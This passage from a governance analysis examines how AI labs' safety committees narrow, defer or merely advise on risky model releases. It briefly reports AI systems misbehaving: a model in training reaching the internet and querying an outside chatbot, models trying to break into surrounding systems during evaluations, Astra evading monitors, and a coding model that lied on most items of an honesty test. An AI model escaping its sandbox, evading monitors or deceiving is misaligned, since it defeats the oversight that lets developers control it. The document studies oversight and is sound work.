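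OpenAI also limited its monitoring by stage. In August 2026 it said it had focused on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Not For Private Gain quotes the company's acknowledgement that its monitors of the models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The limit probably seemed sensible because monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. The company now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs that use tools, for models at or above a set capability level.

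Very little is public about what the board's Safety and Security Committee did. In Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), a spokesperson said that the company was reviewing the incident with the committee's oversight, but this concerns the period after the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures, or whether it had any part in the decisions that led to the attack. If the committee knew and had authority over internal tests, its silence would need explaining. If nobody told it, the failure was in passing on information, as when OpenAI's directors were not told about ChatGPT.

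Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened a Senate inquiry, which may answer some of this. Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and noted that the company had redacted many important details from its report.

The incident led OpenAI to widen the scope of its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a planned revision of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said would cover training and deployment together. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out measures to contain models during research, test their alignment and watch them closely during internal use, and guard against misuse and misalignment after release. Besides describing safeguards, a revised framework would need to establish who can stop a test and on what grounds.

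### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Interpretation can narrow a mandate without anyone changing the rules. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cyber capability. The Midas Project soon accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required, and so of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

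The disagreement is about safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research. Three passages in the Preparedness Framework are relevant.

A High cyber rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment that meet its High standard "for large-scale internal deployment", regardless of what else the model can do.

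In the second passage, next to the first in a description of the risk, OpenAI wrote that a model able to bypass its controls could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine the company's handling of every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without a person directing it.

The third passage is in the long-range autonomy row of the table of research categories, under "Potential response". It calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category.

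The Midas Project held that the High rating was enough to trigger the safeguards. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" and could give that impression. It explained that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and promised to make this clearer in future versions. The two readings can be set side by side:

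| Reading | Conditions for requiring the safeguards |
|---|---|
| Midas Project | High cyber capability |
| OpenAI | High cyber capability and long-range autonomy |

OpenAI's reading fits the framework's purpose. If the danger arises only when a model can act alone for a long time, a model that cannot do so may not need the protection. A very literal reading of the third passage is also problematic, because it would have required a misalignment report for every release OpenAI had treated as High in biology since ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The heading "Potential response" suggests something less definite.

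The wording of the first passage still supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI put the condition about autonomy in its explanation of the risk and left it out of the list of requirements, where an employee checking compliance would look. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

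Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). But OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

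The evidence in the safety report is mixed. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations. In OpenAI's own exercises, the model attacked simulated networks and succeeded in 80% of scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. The company wrote that these results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

OpenAI was also more cautious about the cyber condition than the autonomy condition. It rated the model High in cyber capability because it could not rule that level out, although it had no definitive evidence. For autonomy, it relied on having no evidence that the model had the ability. If it had also asked whether it could rule out autonomy, it might have needed the safeguards under its own interpretation.

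If the stricter reading was correct, OpenAI was not ready to use the model on a large scale internally. The company had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but it checked activity only afterwards, and it conceded that this could not prevent harm in the way a safeguards report on internal use would require. The Hugging Face incident later confirmed that internal work with capable models can be dangerous, but it involved different models and does not show which reading was right.

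This case counts as a decision, because the Safety Advisory Group gave a judgment on autonomy and OpenAI published an interpretation with reasons. The company has not explained who settled the meaning of the clause, or when. It wrote only that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. The framework gives the group the final say on whether a model is covered, which is a separate question from what the framework requires of covered models. OpenAI released the model without first amending the text.

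No regulator or court appears to have settled the dispute. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain, whose report Calvin co-wrote, still said only that some people had claimed a violation. In the meantime, OpenAI has made the Frontier Governance Framework its official framework under SB 53. It has no equivalent of the disputed clause, so a similar release today would be harder to challenge under California law.

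### Readings at other companies

Several developers have made similar arguments, usually that a model falls outside the class a rule covers. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, it said the model was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained to Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing evaluations of powerful models.

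Gallagher describes two further cases. xAI had a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the rule, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Google had committed to running new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied, and later said that Google had run additional ones.

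The case against xAI is stronger than the case against Google. Google says it tested the update, so the complaint is mainly about what it published and when. xAI's model did not meet a numerical threshold, and the company claimed an exception that Gallagher does not report seeing in the rule. Dishonesty is also more of a concern in a coding model, which can act on a computer with little supervision.

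Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, says in a passage Gallagher quotes that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. But the pressure is strongest when a rule has burdensome consequences, so a company may be most inclined to read its strictest rules narrowly.

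### What counts as "safety and security"

The most important unanswered question of interpretation is how far the authority of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, extends. Under the restructuring agreements with the Attorneys General, the committee has a contractual right of approval over company actions "relating to safety and security". Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never published its interpretation of this phrase or the contract that contains it. The nonprofit board's written resolution on the committee's authority is not public either.

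The committee has used its authority to delay models, so the phrase covers at least some releases, but how much more it covers is uncertain. Resuming a dangerous internal test is a security matter in the ordinary sense, but the company could argue that it is a research decision. A flattering chatbot might count as a safety problem or a product fault. Not For Private Gain also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

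A similar phrase determines what the operating company's directors may consider. On safety and security issues, they must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, they may consider both. By classifying a matter as commercial, management could therefore remove the committee's right of approval and let the directors weigh the cost of delay.

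There is no evidence that anyone has used the phrase in this way, and the private contract may define it well. The contract's secrecy mainly affects people outside the committee. An employee who thinks a test needs the committee's approval cannot check, and neither can a journalist who hears that the committee was not consulted. OpenAI could solve this by publishing a few paragraphs.

### When a narrow mandate is justified

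A committee that tries to judge everything will judge many things badly. A virologist may know nothing about loneliness, and a psychologist may be unable to interpret a test of hacking ability. OpenAI gives a related reason for the high threshold in its Preparedness Framework: it wants the most severe risks to get attention in proportion to their size. It says other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms.

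Narrow rules can also be stricter. OpenAI can attach a definite consequence to a High rating in biology because it has defined the danger and designed tests for it. If the same committee also had to consider politeness, political bias and emotional reliance, it would probably weigh them all against the benefits of release, and management would find it easier to argue with the result. A rating in one of the framework's few categories led OpenAI to hold back Astra.

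There are good reasons to give a question to a different body, but they do not justify leaving it with no one. Suppose that in April 2025 a tester had warned that the new GPT-4o was making lonely users dependent on it. The Safety Advisory Group could have answered that this was not one of its categories. The misuse investigators could have said that no user had broken a rule, and the researchers studying emotional reliance could have said that they had no role in launches. Each answer would have been correct, and the warning could have passed from group to group without anyone having to rule on it.

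A scope limit is harmless if another named body is responsible for the excluded question, has the authority to delay or change what the objector is worried about, and receives the question while a delay would still help. A team that bans abusive accounts after release can handle some persuasion risks, but it cannot decide whether to release the model. Google DeepMind's two councils might divide safety questions sensibly between them, but the company has published too little about their mandates for an outsider to tell.

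Companies could check for gaps between mandates with a simple rule. A committee that declined a question as outside its mandate would record which body should take it, and would keep the question on its own agenda until that body accepted it. If no body did, the chief executive would have to rule on the question or assign it to someone. The rule would add little work where the mandates had few gaps, and elsewhere it would give the committee a list of questions that nobody owned, which the directors could ask to see.

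## Deferral: when asking for more evidence replaces a ruling

A committee defers when it accepts responsibility for a question but postpones its ruling, usually by asking for more evidence or planning a later review. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can defer by recommending a deep dive into a model's abilities or further evaluation of its safeguards.

The effect of a deferral depends on whether the release goes ahead by default without a ruling, which the minutes may not show. Suppose a committee asks for three more weeks of tests on a model due out on Monday. If the company holds the model, the committee has blocked it for three weeks. If the company releases it on Monday anyway, the committee has in effect approved it, and the public bears the risk during the tests.

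Asking for more evidence is often right, and a committee that ruled on everything immediately would make more mistakes. A deferral becomes a non-decision only if it lasts until a ruling can no longer prevent what the objector feared. Delaying a product doesn't by itself settle whether the company should offer it, as with OpenAI's delay of an adult mode for ChatGPT.

### The garbage can model

Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen offered an explanation of how organisations make choices without solving the problems that arise in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972). They described what they called organised anarchies, with universities as their main example. People in these organisations have unclear or inconsistent goals, do not fully understand how the organisation's methods work, and drift in and out of its decisions. Safety review at an AI company is at least partly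 like this, since nobody fully understands why a large model behaves as it does.

In the model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice arrive separately. An occasion for choice, such as a meeting about a budget, is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have. What goes into each one depends partly on which other cans are available. An employee who doubts an AI model's honesty might take the concern to a release review, a revision of the company's safety rules, or a discussion of research plans.

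Cohen, March and Olsen distinguished three ways in which an organisation then makes a choice:

1. Resolution: participants work on the problems attached to the choice until they have solved them, and then decide.
2. Oversight: participants decide quickly, before any problems attach themselves to the choice. "Oversight" here means overlooking something, not supervising it.
3. Flight: the problems move to another occasion for choice, which leaves participants free to make the original choice. The problems remain unsolved.

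Flight is the closest of these to deferral. In a hypothetical release review, two concerns each need eight hours of work. The committee has done ten of the sixteen hours when management announces a revision of the safety rules, and both concerns move to the agenda for the revision. The release review now has no concerns attached, so the committee approves the model that afternoon. Nobody has rejected either concern, and both could move again when the revision runs into difficulty.

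The three researchers turned their theory into a computer simulation. Each run had ten participants, ten choices and 20 problems, and lasted 20 periods. A participant could work on only one choice at a time, and a problem could attach to only one. Participants and problems both moved to whichever available choice seemed closest to a decision. The simulated organisation made a choice once participants had put in as much energy as the attached problems required. The researchers ran the simulation under 324 combinations of conditions, such as workload, the order in which problems arrived, and the rules about who could work on what.

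In the simulated organisations, resolution was the most common way of making a choice only when the rules kept problems from moving freely, and in some runs with a light workload. Otherwise the organisations relied heavily on flight and oversight, and more so as the workload grew. Important problems were more likely to be solved than unimportant ones, but important choices were less likely than unimportant ones to solve problems.

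The result about workload matters for companies that release models often. Between 7 October and 5 November 2026, the entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page included an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra, and the launch of GPT-6 Cyber. At that pace, reviewers have less time for each concern, and they can always move an unfinished one to the next release. But frequent releases give an employee more chances to raise the concern again.

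*Recycling the Garbage Can* (Bendor, Moe and Shotts, 2001) argued that the program did not match the theory it was supposed to represent. The simulated participants tended to move together from choice to choice, although the theory describes people who come and go independently. A simulation also shows only what follows from its own rules, so this one is poor evidence about how often flight happens in real committees. The idea of flight still gives an investigator a reason to follow a concern after the committee has approved the release, because the concern may have moved to a meeting about something else.

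### What waiting costs

A calculation shows when a company should hold a release for more evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model's safeguards are inadequate, and that inadequate safeguards would lead to 100 units of harm. The company can run a test that detects inadequate safeguards 80% of the time, and detecting them prevents all later harm. Holding the release during the test causes a loss equivalent to 4 units of harm.

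1. If the company releases now without a test, the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10.
2. If it holds the release and tests, it misses 20% of failures, so the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2. Adding the cost of waiting gives 6.
3. If it releases the model while testing, some harm may arrive before the result. Let *s* be the share of harm that arrives by then. The expected cost is 0.1 × (0.8 × 100*s* + 0.2 × 100), which simplifies to 2 + 8*s*.

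Holding is better than releasing while testing when 2 + 8*s* is greater than 6, which means when *s* is greater than one half.

| Choice | Cost of waiting | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, no test | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Hold and test | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Release while testing, a quarter of the harm comes early | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Release while testing, three quarters of the harm comes early | 0 | 8 | 8 |
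| Release during a study on which nobody must act | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Hold for a study on which nobody must act | 4 | 10 | 14 |

Releasing first can therefore make sense if the harm would build up slowly and the company can withdraw the model. With a downloadable model, catching a failure after release does not stop the later harm, so the expected harm is close to 10 even if the result comes quickly.

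A study that nobody has to act on leaves the expected harm at 10, however good the study is. Holding the release for such a study is the worst choice in the table, because it adds the loss from delay without reducing the harm. If *a* is the chance that someone acts on a bad result, the expected loss from holding is 14 − 8*a*, which is less than the loss from releasing immediately only if *a* is greater than one half. A committee that asks for a test should therefore also find out who would have to act on the result.

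The calculation also shows when to stop asking for more evidence. If the test finds nothing wrong, the chance that the safeguards are inadequate falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or about 2.2%. A second, independent test of the same quality would prevent only about 1.7 units of expected harm, and delaying the release for it would lose another 4 units. Managers could fairly complain if the committee kept asking for more tests. But if the possible harm were 1,000 units instead of 100, the second test would prevent about 17 units of expected harm and be well worth the delay.

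A company also has to estimate the harm a delay would do, which may go beyond lost revenue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities went beyond its ability to control them, but withdrew this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. That may be true, and it would make holding the release in the example more harmful. But outsiders cannot easily check this harm, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to overestimate it.

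### Delays with the release on hold

The best evidence that a review body has used deferral to protect the public is Zico Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. In the transcript passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

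The releases waited for the committee in these cases, so its requests for data worked as temporary refusals. The committee could apparently use this power to delay without a confrontation. Kolter knew the events at first hand and testified under oath, although he also had an interest in showing that his committee was effective.

His testimony does not say which models were delayed, why, or for how long, and these details are not public, so we cannot judge how much the delays achieved. His description could fit a committee that held a model for two months until engineers rebuilt a safeguard, or one that moved a meeting by three days because a report was late.

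If the committee delays a model by asking for data, the data can arrive and the model can be released without the committee ever having said what worried it. A formal request for a delay gives management something to answer, and the directors can later check whether management answered it. The committee also needs someone to interpret the data. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to supporting them. Without such staff, they may have to rely on management to explain the data they requested.

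Anthropic has used a rule that makes it less dangerous to leave a question open: it applies protections when it cannot clearly rule out that a model needs them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It could no longer clearly rule out the need, as it had for earlier models, and a firm answer would take more detailed study.

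Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required it to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. Anthropic therefore used automated classifiers to block dangerous conversations about such weapons in real time, and strengthened its security against theft of the model. With these protections in place, it could postpone ruling on the model's abilities.

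The rule also gives the company a reason to finish the study. A company that releases a model with ordinary safeguards while it investigates gains from every month that the investigation continues. Under Anthropic's rule, until the investigation is finished, the company keeps paying for stronger protections that may be unnecessary, and some users with harmless questions about biology keep getting refusals.

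Anthropic could apply this rule because it had already defined the higher level of protection. A company that has not defined one can still decide to be careful, but it has to work out what being careful requires while the release decision is pending.

### A standard left for later

OpenAI was in that position with Astra. Its 2025 framework described safeguards for models at the High level but left those for the Critical level to a later update. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, noted at the time that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

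Leaving the standard for later was defensible in April 2025. OpenAI had no models at the Critical level, and it is hard to design protections against abilities nobody has seen. OpenAI had also committed to halt the development of any Critical model until the standard was written, which on paper gave it a strong reason to write it in time.

The first warning was GPT-5.3-Codex's High cyber rating in February 2026. The events of August and September followed about six months later.

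| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted the large training run |
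| 1 September | OpenAI rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI released Astra |
| 20 September | A model in training got limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training safeguards |

OpenAI responded quickly at first. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had reached its conclusion the night before. OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests, and planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

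The pause in training was a sacrifice for OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described it as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development in response to safety concerns. However, the rule about Critical models was not the only reason for the pause. OpenAI later said it had paused training after the Hugging Face attack to make its training systems more secure, so it might have done so even if Astra had been a weaker model.

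OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra either. It continued some training and evaluation that already met the new security requirements, along with smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The company could reasonably do this under its framework, because until 1 September it had said only that the model might be Critical. For such a model, the framework required extra safeguards but not a complete halt. OpenAI then confirmed the rating and announced that the safeguards were good enough in the same document, so the strict duty to halt development never clearly applied.

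The new safeguards were substantial. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, based on the Hugging Face attack, gave models very hard tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56% of the tests that simulated the original environment, while Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring that could stop the model mid-task, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

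These figures show that Astra was better protected than the model before it, but not how much protection a Critical model needs. OpenAI had not published a required level beforehand, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have held Astra back if the model had refused 80% of the prompts.

Not For Private Gain made a similar complaint while the release was still pending. It wrote that OpenAI had "improvised at the moment of need" instead of applying standards it already had. It credited the company for promising in August to update the framework, but objected that OpenAI was responding to a serious incident instead of acting before one.

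OpenAI has a reasonable defence. A standard written in 2025 would have missed much of what the company learned from the Hugging Face attack, and might have made engineers spend time on the wrong protections. OpenAI had committed to specifying safeguards before further development, and it can argue that its August and September announcements did this. It had said only that it "expected" to update the framework first.

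The complaint is still right that this order of events is risky. If the same people write a standard and judge a finished model against it in the same few weeks, they may settle on one that the model can pass. There is no evidence that this happened with Astra, but a standard published in advance would have let outsiders check.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the promised revision yet. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". The entries on its safety news page from 7 October to 9 November include a new version of the Model Spec, but not a new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had also committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, although it could have done so without changing the text.

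OpenAI's practices have changed more than its framework has. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises OpenAI's 18 November account of them. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them.

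The missing standard still matters for future models, because most of what OpenAI worked out for Astra concerns cyberattacks and models that act without permission. Reviewers could not use it to decide what protections to require for a model that could help an expert design a new pathogen, which the framework also classes as a Critical capability. If such a model appeared now, OpenAI would again have to halt development or specify the safeguards while people waited to use it.

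### Signs that a deferral will lapse

A deferral is likely to lapse if it has no date, no named owner and no statement of what evidence would settle the question. Without a date, the answer is never overdue. If nobody owns the question, each person can assume that someone else is working on it. And if nobody has said what evidence would be enough, any result can lead to a request for more. Four of OpenAI's deferrals in 2026 differ on these points.

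| Deferral | Public date or time limit | Named owner | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising the Preparedness Framework | None | None | None stated |
| Investigating Astra's ability to evade monitors | None | None | None stated |
| Pausing research work in August | None | None | The work meets the new security requirements |
| Checking a highest-priority monitoring alert | 30 minutes | Safety, security and research teams | Conclusive evidence of a false alarm |

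The investigation of Astra's ability to evade monitors is a deferral made while the model is already on sale. OpenAI's reasons for not waiting were that the evasion occurred mainly when testers asked for it, and that in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The company can also still restrict or withdraw the model. After the release, on 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's safety report that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions. But it is not public who would have to act if such results became worse, or how bad they would have to be to require action.

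An end date matters less when work stays on hold and people know what conditions will let it resume. The August pause had no public end date, but OpenAI set security requirements, reviewed the paused research one piece at a time, and let each piece resume when it was safe. Researchers wanted to resume their work, so they had a strong reason to meet the requirements.

The rule for monitoring alerts is the most complete of the four because it specifies a deadline, an owner, the evidence required and a default. If OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the three teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

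An incident on 20 September showed how hard even a rule like this can be to follow. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent working on a search task in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after about two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the limit by roughly two hours. OpenAI now stops the work automatically when its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, so staff can take as long as they need to investigate.

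## Advisory status: when a recommendation binds nobody

A body has advisory status when its conclusions bind nobody. The company can disregard its view even when that view is clear and delivered on time. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this status on most questions, as do most of the outside councils that technology companies set up.

The case against such bodies runs roughly as follows:

1. An advisory body cannot stop anything.
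2. Management does not have to answer its advice.
3. If nobody stops a plan or answers the objection to it, the objection goes unsettled.
4. Contested questions that go to an advisory body therefore go unsettled.

The argument has a gap, because managers who do not have to answer a recommendation may answer it anyway. The claims about power and duty also hold for only some bodies. Advice can stop a product if ignoring it would harm the company enough, and some companies have promised to reply to advice.

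### OpenAI's rules for its Safety Advisory Group

Under Appendix B of OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, leadership (the chief executive or a designee) appoints the group and has the final say on releases. The group has more authority on a few other questions.

| Question | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework cover a doubtful case? | Makes the final determination | No stated role |
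| How could a model cause severe harm? | Reviews and approves the company's analysis | No stated role |
| Does a model that may be near the Critical level need deeper tests? | Decides when to request them | No stated role |
| Are the safeguards good enough for release? | Assesses them and recommends | Makes the final decision |
| Should the framework change? | Reviews proposals and recommends | Makes the final decision |
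| What should the company spend on future safeguards? | Can recommend investments | Provides the resources |

The group can therefore insist that a model go through review and influence what evidence the company collects, but it cannot hold back the model's release once the review is over.

The advisory group may not get to finish its review either. OpenAI clarified that leadership can make decisions without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", the US Senate's term for blocking a vote by prolonging debate.

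Such a rule is reasonable, because without it a committee could block a release by never finishing its report, and never have to defend that decision. But OpenAI did not limit the clause to cases of delay. As written, the chief executive could approve a release before the group had met, when there would be no recommendation to reject. OpenAI does not seem to need the clause for emergencies, because the appendix has a separate fast track for risks that develop quickly.

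The group's chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the group could recommend a release that the chair favoured and most members opposed. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but the framework has no rule about recording dissent.

Suppose the group advised against a release and the chief executive approved it anyway. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasoning for major releases, but not the group's recommendation. Employees could ask for a summary of the recommendation and compare it with what the company did, unless OpenAI considered the details too sensitive to share. The directors could ask for a report and reverse the decision, but the framework does not require leadership to tell them that it rejected the group's advice, or to reply to the group.

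No later document appears to have changed these rules. In May 2026 OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and its new Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to Appendix B for how it governs releases. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework.

The promised revision could change the group's position. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI no longer thinks it fits the systems the company is building. However, when OpenAI announced reforms to monitoring, alignment and security in August, it did not mention the group's powers.

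The Frontier Governance Framework did add one duty for OpenAI, which now has to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform the document, but OpenAI can justify the release as a whole without mentioning the group's particular objection.

### Would a veto help?

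In the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to OpenAI was to remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. The Institute recommended this even though its reviewers gave OpenAI's safety framework a C+, second only to Anthropic's B-.

The chief executive has to think about revenue and competitors as well as safety, while the group's main job is to judge the evidence. If the group finds the safeguards inadequate, the chief executive has the strongest reason to disagree and can now overrule it, which a veto for the group would prevent.

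If OpenAI gave the group a veto, the chief executive would still choose its members and chair, and could decline to reappoint them after a year. The veto would give the chief executive more reason to appoint people who would seldom block a product. Members might also speak less freely if an objection automatically stopped a launch that hundreds of colleagues had worked on. To make the veto independent, OpenAI would have to move the appointments elsewhere, for example to the board's committee, and drop the clause that lets leadership decide without the group.

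A veto would also change who answers for a release. At present the chief executive accepts the remaining risk, and the directors can hold them to account. If a release needed the group's approval, the chief executive could say the experts had cleared the model.

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, together decided whether a model needed stronger protections and whether to release it. Before going ahead, they had to send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the report on the model's capabilities, and the feedback from inside and outside the company.

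This arrangement did not give reviewers a veto either. Both decision-makers were executives, and the directors did not have to approve the release. But an objection in the feedback went to the directors and trustees before the release, whether or not the executives agreed with it, whereas OpenAI's directors would have to ask for it.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and backed away from earlier commitments to pause. The Institute wants Anthropic to reverse that change, but none of the Institute's main recommendations to the company concerns who makes the final decision.

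### How advice can have force without a veto

The earlier example of a company choosing safeguards between 0 and 10 can show how much influence an adviser has. Management wants 2 and the reviewer wants 7. This time the reviewer recommends a level, and management either adopts it or overrides the reviewer and chooses 2. Overriding leaves management *k* points worse off, because of bad publicity, questions from directors or resignations.

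1. If management overrides, it gets the level it wants and loses *k*.
2. If it adopts a recommendation *r* between 2 and 7, it ends up *r* − 2 points from what it wants.
3. It therefore adopts the recommendation whenever *r* − 2 is no more than *k*.
4. A reviewer who knows this recommends 2 + *k*, or 7 if *k* is 5 or more.

| Cost of an override | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any level | 2 |
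| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 7 | 7 |

In the earlier example, a reviewer who could only approve or block a release got 4 points. An adviser does better if overriding the advice lowers management's score by more than 2 points, because the adviser chooses the proposal.

Secrecy reduces what management can expect to lose by overriding the reviewer. Suppose management would lose 10 points if outsiders learned of an override, but there is only a 10% chance that they will. The expected loss is 1 point, and the reviewer can get only 3. If the company always published its overrides, the reviewer could get 7 without any new power to block a release.

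In this model, overrides never happen if both sides know the cost, because the reviewer asks only for what management will accept. In practice, people misjudge the cost, and some reviewers will state their real view even if management is likely to reject it.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which sells Tasers, body cameras and software to police forces, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The company adopted some of the board's advice, appeared ready to reject other advice, and did not ask the board to review one plan at all.

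In June 2019 Axon's advisory board recommended against putting facial recognition on police body cameras. It concluded that the technology was not reliable enough and would at least have to become far more accurate and work equally well across races and genders. Axon publicly agreed not to sell face matching on its cameras for now. The board had no power to forbid the product, so its advice took effect only because the company accepted it.

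In 2022 Axon consulted the board about a narrow pilot of a drone that carried a Taser, which police would use only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. Members understood that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible pilot would need, and they began to prepare a public report.

A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop Taser drones for schools, linked to surveillance cameras. The plan was much wider than the pilot the board had rejected, and Axon had never put it to the board for review. Members who heard of it shortly beforehand urged the company to hold back, then criticised it publicly on the day it was announced.

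Within days, nine members resigned and Axon paused the project. The timing suggests that the resignations mattered, but people outside the company had also strongly criticized the plan, so it is impossible to say how much the board achieved by itself. Smith seems to have underestimated the consequences of ignoring the board. It is therefore too strong to say that an advisory body cannot stop anything, although these advisers had to resign to have an effect.

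Axon's school plan fits gatekeeping better than override. In voting against the pilot, the board had clearly advised against a smaller version of the same idea, but it had no chance to examine drones in classrooms, where children would be present and people other than police officers might operate them. By going straight to the public, Axon avoided a second vote that it would probably have lost, but it still made a decision, and everyone knew the decision was Axon's.

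It is also hard for an advisory board to use resignation as leverage more than once. After nine members left Axon's board, little remained of the group that had set the conditions for facial recognition in 2019. Axon later created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which is also only advisory.

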